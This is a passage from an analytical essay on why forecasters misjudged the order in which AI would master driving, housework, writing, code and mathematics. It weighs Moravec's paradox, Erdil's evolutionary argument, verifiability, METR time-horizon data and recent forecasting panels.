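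Learning from examples breaks the second step. Autor and colleagues gave reading the handwriting on a cheque as an example of a nonroutine task. A programmer who tries to define a 7 has to handle sevens with a bar and sevens that are hard to tell from ones. A neural network instead receives thousands of handwritten digits with the right answers. It guesses, and a training procedure works out how much each number inside the network contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. After enough rounds, the network reads sevens well without anyone having defined one. Language models learn in the same way, with the next word as the right answer. Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox", and add that the trained systems can rarely explain to people what they have learned.

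Given the evidence available in 2003, the model was a sensible description of what computers had done. Autor and colleagues rightly qualified their claims with "at present" and "yet", and noted that neural networks were under development but had played little part in the computer revolution. The model was already doubtful as a forecast, because by 1998 a neural network built by Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T was reading several million cheques a day.

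The model also can't explain the whole expected order. It classes truck driving and cleaning, like legal writing, as beyond computers, so the expectation that general-purpose robots would come first must have had another source.

### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane, two of the same economists, applied the argument to the future. They expected well-paid people to concentrate increasingly on "expert thinking", or solving problems that have no routine solution, and on "complex communication", such as persuading and explaining. Their example of a task at the opposite extreme from arithmetic was turning left across oncoming traffic. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce what a driver does.

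Six years later Google announced that its cars were driving themselves on public roads. In the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, the columnist John Naughton admitted that he too would once have thought computers couldn't drive in cities, and said Google's car had proved this wrong. He still didn't expect driverless cars on the roads soon, with good reason. The project's founder, Sebastian Thrun, thought the car could drive itself about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, while an average American drives about 250,000 miles between crashes. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that much work was left.

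Levy and Murnane had been wrong about driving in principle but nearly right in practice, since they had written only that it was enormously difficult "at present" outside highly structured situations. If computers could drive without written rules, the lack of such rules was no longer a reason to think they could not write. Many forecasters came to expect automated driving sooner but did not change their forecasts for original writing. In slides for a talk, Osborne said that automating mass-market cars "just requires the right algorithm", then asked what people would still be good for and answered creativity and social intelligence.

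After 2010, forecasters reasonably predicted that self-driving cars would arrive sooner than they had thought, although many predicted them too soon. Their continued prediction that creative work would be automated late was harder to justify, because the old argument no longer supported it. They could still point out that nobody had demonstrated a machine that wrote well, while people in Mountain View could already see a self-driving car.

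### Language as the last problem

Forecasters also put language late because they believed a machine would need general intelligence to understand it. AI researchers called such problems "AI-complete", by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of computer science. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for a huge class of others, and solving an AI-complete problem would likewise mean solving all of AI.

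This was plausible because understanding even a short sentence can require knowledge of the world. In "Anna poured water from the jug into the glass until it was full", "it" means the glass, but if the last word is "empty", "it" means the jug. Grammar allows either reading, so the reader has to know what happens when people pour water. Other sentences require knowledge of marriage, debt or the weather, so a program that could cope with any text would seem to need common sense about everything.

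Programs of the time did fail in this way. Autor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who said in 1999 that idioms, metaphors and bad grammar derailed language programs. In a 2016 contest built on ambiguous pronouns, the best entry got only 58% right. Frey and Osborne pointed to the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges chat by text with a program and a person and try to tell which is which. They thought programs kept failing because people have a great deal of common sense that they can't put into words and that somebody would have to give the machine. This is Polanyi's argument, which their paper had already set aside for driving.

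The belief was sensible until about 2018, but it contained two mistakes. One was to assume that a machine must understand text as a person does before it can write anything useful. Autor and colleagues had warned against this kind of reasoning, noting that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without checking signatures or making polite conversation. GPT-3 likewise wrote convincing short news articles, although it lost coherence in longer ones.

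The other mistake was to infer from the link between language and general ability that both would arrive late. A close link implies only that they should arrive together. Training on text gave models some of the common sense that people had thought a machine would need before it could use language, and the same models went on to write code and prove theorems. The link was therefore partly real, and it was a reason to expect that a good language program could do many other things.

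It is unclear how much this belief shaped the forecasts, since few forecasters mention it. Moravec came close to mentioning it when he put general reasoning after an understanding of the physical world. The researchers surveyed in 2016 evidently did not think a school essay required general intelligence, because they expected machines to write one about 35 years before machines could do every task.

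### Human effort as a measure of difficulty

In March 1964 a committee whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. Levy and Murnane explain how the committee could have gone wrong. A computer could already play good chess, which people find hard, so it was easy to assume that it would soon do what a four-year-old can do, such as cross a crowded room and pick an apple out of a bowl of fruit. Forty years later, researchers still had not solved that problem.

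People who judge difficulty by human effort will expect machines to fold laundry before they drive, to drive before they practise medicine, and to write novels last. Only this reason, of those discussed here, explains the whole expected order by itself. Apart from the robot race, respondents to the 2016 survey generally gave later dates to tasks that fewer people can do. They were not asked for their reasons, so this pattern only suggests that they judged difficulty by human effort.

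Prestige probably added to the effect. Lee suggested that creating might be the reason people exist, which is hard to believe while expecting software to take over creative work. Experience also seemed to show that the more admired professions were safe from automation. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that automation would require great numbers of highly trained people, and he was right for the next half-century. But he was predicting demand for workers, which can grow either because machines can't do their work or because machines make them more productive.

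Assuming that tasks hard for people would also be hard for AI was the least defensible of the reasons, even at the time. Chess programs and clumsy robots had contradicted it since the 1960s, and Moravec had stated the contrary rule in 1988. Human effort does help predict the order of tasks of the same kind. AI systems wrote good school essays before good novels, and won olympiad silver before gold. The mistake was using human effort to compare different kinds of tasks, such as writing a novel and doing laundry.

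### Trends that people could see

Forecasters in the mid-2010s also had much more progress to extrapolate from in some fields than in others. In the best-known annual contest for recognising objects in photographs, the winner's error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. A DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, two months before the 2016 survey began. Self-driving cars had improved just as visibly since the desert races. Text generators, by contrast, could write plausible sentences but wandered off the subject within a paragraph.

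Specialists did have one trend to follow, the fall in language models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. In February 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google reduced the best score for a single model on a standard test from 51 to 30. This was rapid progress, but nobody knew what perplexity a good essay required, so specialists couldn't use the trend to predict when a model would write one.

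GPT-2, released in February 2019, was the first widely noticed system that could stay on a subject for several paragraphs. The researchers surveyed that autumn could extrapolate from it, which may be why they moved their forecast for an AI-written bestseller so much earlier. Branwen and Kokotajlo could also extrapolate from GPT-3.

Relying on visible trends was sensible, and better than relying on prestige. But forecasters who saw no trend in AI writing could easily conclude that it was far off, when they simply lacked evidence about when it would arrive. The honest response would have been to give a wide range of dates. A visible trend could also mislead, as the car companies found.

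### Does the reversal depend on the threshold?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the forecasters were right, because the first demonstrations came in roughly the expected order. On this view, the order seems reversed only because people compare a mass-market chatbot with a robot that must be perfect.

The dated record allows a test using nine pairs, each matching factory robots, driverless taxis or housework with essay-quality text, working code or images. The table counts the pairs in which each side came first.

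| Threshold | Physical work first | Text, code or images first | Within about a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-level | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First paid public service | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Paid use at large scale | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The sceptic is right that the answer changes with the threshold, but a first demonstration is a poor test of these forecasts because some demonstrations came before the forecasts did. Factory robots were at work before anyone in the opening table except Simon made a prediction, and the Berkeley robot had folded towels before Frey and Osborne published theirs. Counting first demonstrations would also mean counting AARON's drawings from the 1970s, which would put making pictures before folding towels and driving taxis.

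The more specific forecasts set a stricter standard anyway, such as folding as fast as a shop employee or providing a majority of Lyft's rides. Without the factory robots, six pairs remain, with text, code and images each compared to housework and driving. All three reached human level before housework did, but whether they did so before driving is too close to call. All three came into large-scale use before both housework and driving.

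Language therefore came before household robots by every threshold except that of a single demonstration, but whether it came before driving depends on the threshold.

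## What helps to predict which capabilities come first

Forecasters who judged tasks by human effort got the order wrong. Six capabilities provide a small test for a better guide. AI reached human level in images and school essays in 2022, in driving within mapped areas in about 2023, in programming jobs lasting hours in about 2025, and in research mathematics in 2026. It has not yet done so in laundry. The date for code is debatable, because Codex could already write short programs in 2021.

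### Moravec's argument and Erdil's repair

Moravec used the evolutionary age of a skill to predict how hard it would be for machines. In passages from his 1988 book quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argued that the large sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. He called conscious reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Everyone descends from animals that saw and moved well, so people are superb at both without noticing. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed it seemed difficult only because people had not yet mastered it.

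The argument has a gap, because human genes could not hold so much experience. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated the shortfall in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes (two bits per pair would make it 750). On either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the connections. Evolution can therefore have shaped only the brain's general design, some instincts and the way it learns, so each child still has to learn to see and grasp.

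Erdil then estimated how much computing that learning takes. The brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

Erdil estimated that the leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computing as this, and far more data. He concluded that the brain must have a better way of learning the skills at which people still did better. Evolution would have improved this learning most for skills that are very old and very important for survival, such as seeing and handling things. Reasoning is too recent to have benefited much. Basic communication is old, but Erdil thought there was little evolutionary pressure to perfect it, since communicating well helps little when others communicate badly.

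Erdil also proposed a rough way to identify the skills that evolution has refined most, based on how much people differ in them. Nearly everyone can see and walk about equally well, while the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones. People mistake highly refined abilities for simple ones because everybody has them. When the best person far outperforms the median person with the same amount of training, evolution has probably refined the skill less, so AI should be able to automate it earlier. Erdil offered this as one signal among many, and used it with the amount of available data to list what AI would take over next.

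| Erdil's expectation in December 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early: abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Mathematics far ahead of most forecasts; AI research changing fast |
| Early: software engineering | Agents do jobs lasting hours, and engineers supervise them |
| Early: novels, music and digital art | Pictures and songs had already arrived; novels have not |
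| Early: remote parts of senior management, with people keeping the posts | Little evidence; in August even planning a wedding was doubtful |
| Late: car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Still human work |

Some of these were safe choices. Image generators and coding tools were already on sale in 2024, and AI had won olympiad silver that July. Mathematical research was a much bolder choice. In a July 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). However, Erdil gave no dates in his list, and Epoch AI says he has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. A forecaster can predict the order well and still expect the whole sequence to take much longer than it does.

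### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has properly tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. Instead, people remember the examples that surprised them.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Noughts and crosses; judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
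| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of problems like noughts and crosses without writing papers about them, and serious researchers avoid problems that look hopeless. That leaves football and web search. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four boxes, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. If researchers discuss all 100 in the football and web-search boxes but only ten in each of the others, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is:

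(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) ÷ (110 × 110) ≈ −0.8

Choosing examples because they fit a pattern can create the appearance of a strong paradox where none exists. The six capabilities here are open to this objection, since they became famous for reversing the expected order. The 2016 survey is less open to it, because its organisers fixed their list of milestones before anyone knew the results.

Narayanan's objection refutes the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. The order of the six capabilities also contradicts that version, because AI reached research mathematics, the hardest of them for people, after essays, images and driving. Erdil's version is easier to defend, because he claims only that evolution gave people a particular advantage in seeing and moving, and he allows for differences in data.

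Narayanan is less convincing on reasoning. He argues that the early reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed worlds with complete rules, such as arranging blocks. Reasoning about open-ended matters needs common sense, and he wrote that AI able to replace human experts in fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". But in September 2026 an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Todd counts hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis written for the proof checker Lean.

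Those results contradict Narayanan's conclusion for at least one science, but they fit his own suggestion that a lack of verifiers may be holding AI back. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each. The ideas mathematics may need are open-ended, but a computer can check a finished formal proof. Nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence about how soon AI will argue cases as well as a good barrister.

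### Data, checking, mistakes and hardware

Text was the first kind of human work available in enormous quantities in a form computers could read. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 1,700 years without sleep to read that much. People also didn't have to label the text, because a model learns by predicting the next word, and the text already contains the correct answer.

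Code was also available in large quantities, and a computer can run it. A model can therefore write many programs and learn from which ones pass tests. This method, called reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. It lets the model keep improving after it has learned what it can from human examples.

Robots had neither advantage. The web is full of videos of people folding shirts, but a video doesn't record how hard the fingers press. In 2023, researchers at 21 institutions pooled their recordings in a collection called Open X-Embodiment, which held about a million robot movements from 22 kinds of robot. A robot's size, shape and layout largely determine what it can do, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), so recordings from one design may not suit another. Practice is also slow, because somebody has to unfold the shirt before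 the robot can try again.

Engineers had long worked without data by writing a detailed mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tracks emerging science, explains that this works in a car factory but fails in places not designed for robots.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a computer can check each answer in seconds and many answers at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones meets all of these conditions. Writing an essay meets hardly any of them, and checking its facts can take longer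 than writing it.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading a stranger's program for mistakes is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can judge any number of attempts. So a forecaster should ask whether anyone is writing tests for a task.

Wei supports his law by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But researchers choose benchmarks because they are easy to check, so his evidence has the selection problem Narayanan described. The law also doesn't fit the beginning of the reversal, when essays and pictures were among the first capabilities to arrive. They are hard to score, but a model could learn them by imitation. Verifiability explains much more about 2024 to 2026, when companies applied reinforcement learning to language models, and code and mathematics improved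 fastest.

Cheap checking also lets an unreliable system be useful, as the mathematician John Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out. If a system solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and a checker never errs, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The 95 or so failures use up only computing time, whereas a car can't make 100 attempts at a junction and keep the best. Error tolerance therefore overlaps with verifiability, but the two aren't identical, since a dull birthday poem does no harm even if nobody checks it.

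| Predictor | Expected early | Expected late | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age | Mathematics, code, essays | Driving, laundry | Driving came before research mathematics |
| Gap between median and best | Mathematics above all | Driving, laundry | Mathematics was last of the four digital tasks |
| Recorded human examples | Essays, images, code | Laundry | Little to say about driving against mathematics |
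| Verifiability | Code, mathematics | Essays, images | Essays and images came first |
| Error tolerance | Essays, images, laundry | Driving | Laundry has still not arrived |
| Need for hardware | All four digital tasks | Driving, laundry | Driving came before research mathematics |

The availability of recorded examples is the best predictor for these six tasks. The age of the skill and the need for hardware predict about equally well, but they sort the tasks into the same two groups, so this test can't show which of them matters. Separating their effects requires tasks that use an ancient skill but no robot.

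### Progress measured by domain

Looking at pictures is such a task, and Kelly and colleagues tested it in November 2026. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as "How many mugs in this photograph have no steam rising from them?" or "What colour is the third letter of each word in this neon sign?" The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from the 18 models tested. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

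This supports Moravec and Erdil against the view that only hardware holds machines back, since no question required a robot. It also counts against the idea that data explains everything, because the web has billions of pictures. The 73% doesn't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in an earlier trial.

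*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, gives more detail on the errors. It compares four models on 387 tasks, first on their own and then inside an agent program that lets them work in steps. Working in steps reduced misidentified objects from 181 to 147 and misjudged sizes and distances from 137 to 105. Models also mistook objects that overlapped in the picture for objects lined up in space, an error that would make a robot miss a cup it reached for. The agent program barely reduced these mistakes, from 102 to 101.

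METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measures how fast AI systems are improving in different fields. It extends the time horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, from programming to other fields.

| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions, mathematics contests | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
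| Using a computer by screen and mouse | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's driver assistance | No directly comparable figure | About 20 months |

Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

METR counted a Tesla driving for an hour without the driver having to take over as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at random, once every k minutes on average, the car has a 50% chance of driving at least k × ln 2 minutes without one, so one takeover an hour gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. The data came from owners, who may switch the system on only where they trust it. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but could not get the figures it needed.

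The computer-use result is a better reason not to assume that slow fields stay slow. OSWorld tests agents on simple computer jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. In the original paper's sample of failures, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. In these cases the agents had planned sensibly but missed the button, an example of Moravec's paradox. During 2025 the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, according to Epoch AI, slightly above the 72.4% that people had managed. The median prediction from 421 forecasters had been 60%.

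METR warned that it had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. In its later page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Would the predictors have worked in 2016?

All of this is easier to see in hindsight, so a fairer test is to score the six capabilities from 0 (unfavourable) to 2 (favourable) using only what people knew in 2016.

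| Capability | Recorded examples | Cheap checking | Error tolerance | Little new hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Essays | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Images | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Research mathematics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Driving | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Laundry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In 2016 the web already held vast amounts of prose, photographs and published code. Mathematicians had proof checkers but had written few of their proofs in a form the checkers could process. Google's cars had driven more than a million miles in autonomous mode, and the company could test ordinary driving in simulation, though not the rare events that make driverless cars so hard to prove safe. Google also had up to 14 robot arms picking objects out of bins. They made about 800,000 attempts in two months, none of which involved folding clothes.

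The resulting order is code, then essays and images (tied), then mathematics, driving and laundry. Of the 14 pairs it ranks, ten match the dates of human-level performance, or 13 if code is given the earlier date of 2021. The expected order, scored the same way with ties left out, gets two of 12 pairs right, or three with the earlier date for code.

Those scores were assigned by someone who already knew the answers, which makes the good result less impressive. The column for recorded examples is the most doubtful, because much of the result depends on it and hardly anyone in 2016 would have filled it in this way. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a table from that year in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. Each entry paired an input with a response, such as a loan application with whether the borrower would repay. The table omits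 question answering, programming, mathematics and making pictures.

Most people in the field thought machines learned from labelled pairs of that kind. Essays have no labels, but recordings of driving do, because the movement of the steering wheel is the right response to the view ahead. In 2016 Nvidia trained a network to steer from about 72 hours of such recordings. If only labelled examples count, driving scores 2 in the first column and everything else scores 0. Code then comes first with 5 points, laundry comes last with 2, and the other four tie at 4. A forecaster who reasoned carefully about data in 2016 could therefore have had almost no opinion on whether essay writing or driving would come first.

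Verifiability has the same weakness. People knew that a computer could check a proof, but Wei's law assumes that reinforcement learning works well across many kinds of task, and in 2016 it worked mainly in games. Both predictors depend on training methods, and the most important methods had either not been invented or not yet been shown to work. Error tolerance and the need for hardware depend much less on the training method, so a forecaster in 2016 could have used them with some confidence. They gave enough reason to doubt that driverless fleets would arrive by 2021, or that household robots would arrive before essay-writing software.

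For tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, Erdil recommends extrapolating from trends. The 421 forecasters did this well for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extrapolate, so he recommends asking where machines have the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in learning method. An influential 2023 study of exposure to language models took a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist automation. Erdil expected such tasks to be easier to automate, and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support him.

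### Today's default order: coding and AI research first

Many forecasters now expect roughly the opposite order from the one people expected before 2022. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents begin to transform coding and research in 2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, then concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because automating its own research can put it ahead of its rivals. By 2027 AI does the coding and then the research. Robots appear in large numbers only in 2028, after superhuman systems have helped to design them.

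The scenario adds the developers' goals as a predictor, which none of the older theories include. AI companies know programming well, employ many programmers and gain directly from automating their work. They have no such reasons to automate laundry quickly. Narayanan similarly writes that Moravec's paradox is really about which problems researchers find worth working on.

The scenario's first half has held up well. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, assessed it in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. It judged most of the descriptive predictions on schedule, including the rise of coding agents, but found that AI was helping much less with the rest of AI research. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the forecast.

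METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (2^0.8), which they judged to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

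The estimate is sensitive to the total speed-up assumed. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation then gives between 1.2 and 2.4 for AI's share. AI Futures Project is also grading its own work, and its dates have moved a great deal. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The predicted order of capabilities hardly changed, but the grades test only the first half of it because the scenario's robots are not due yet.

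Expert panels lean the same way, partly because of their definitions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming it comes this century. The definition requires AI to beat nearly all professionals at the non-physical tasks of mainly non-physical occupations, so AI could qualify without being able to do physical work.

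The panel has still underestimated how fast AI would improve at software. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasters made a much larger error about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median forecast gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median was 20% for substantial help with a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Todd, a panel member, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Forecasters had learned from the reversal that writing and coding come early, but they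 still placed mathematical discovery decades away, as the researchers surveyed in 2016 had done. Todd explains that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

### The risk of overlearning the reversal

Current forecasts for robots are moderately cautious. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) showed an estimate of August 2032 for a reliable general household robot, with a range from 2029 to 2038. Only 53 people had contributed. Just 18 forecasters predicted when a robot will be able to safely change a baby's nappy, and their estimate was 2041. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, a larger group gives a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030.

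Forecasters in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect job losses to only partly follow exposure to language models. They expect large losses among lawyers and software developers over the next decade, as measures of exposure would suggest. Those measures rate warehouse workers as safe because the work is physical, but the forecasters expect robots to begin displacing more of them by 2035. They also expect only a mild decline for teachers, despite their high exposure, because parents and schools want a person in the room.

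Events in 2026 justify some caution about putting robots last. The humanoid that won the Beijing half-marathon was about three times as fast as the previous year's winner, although researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected robots to fold laundry before they could race. Legs have been evolving for at least as long as hands, so the age of the skill can't explain why running came first. The likely reason is that running is easier to check. A simulator can measure speed and falls for thousands of virtual robots at once, while cloth is hard to simulate and neat folding is hard to score. Forecasters would do better to ask how much data each physical task has and how easily it can be checked than to treat robotics as one late capability.

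The shortage of recordings could also ease quickly. Sunday Robotics collects data from people who wear special gloves while they do household chores, and the remote operators who steer cleaning robots can produce recordings as they work. Narayanan calls it false comfort to assume that robotics will improve slowly because it is hard, and computer vision is a good precedent for his view. It was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox, yet most of the ideas behind its breakthrough in 2012 and 2013 dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. Anyone who argued in 2010 that sight would stay hard for computers because it evolved long ago was proved wrong about recognising objects within about three years, though not about every kind of seeing.

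Even if robots became skilled enough, companies would still have to build them. Brooks thinks making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one forecaster points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. If each robot worked 18 hours a day at 68% of human speed, as the French towel-folding machine did in its test, it would do the work of about one and a half eight-hour shifts. Replacing 7 million people would then take about 4.6 million robots, about as many industrial robots as the world's factories had in 2024.
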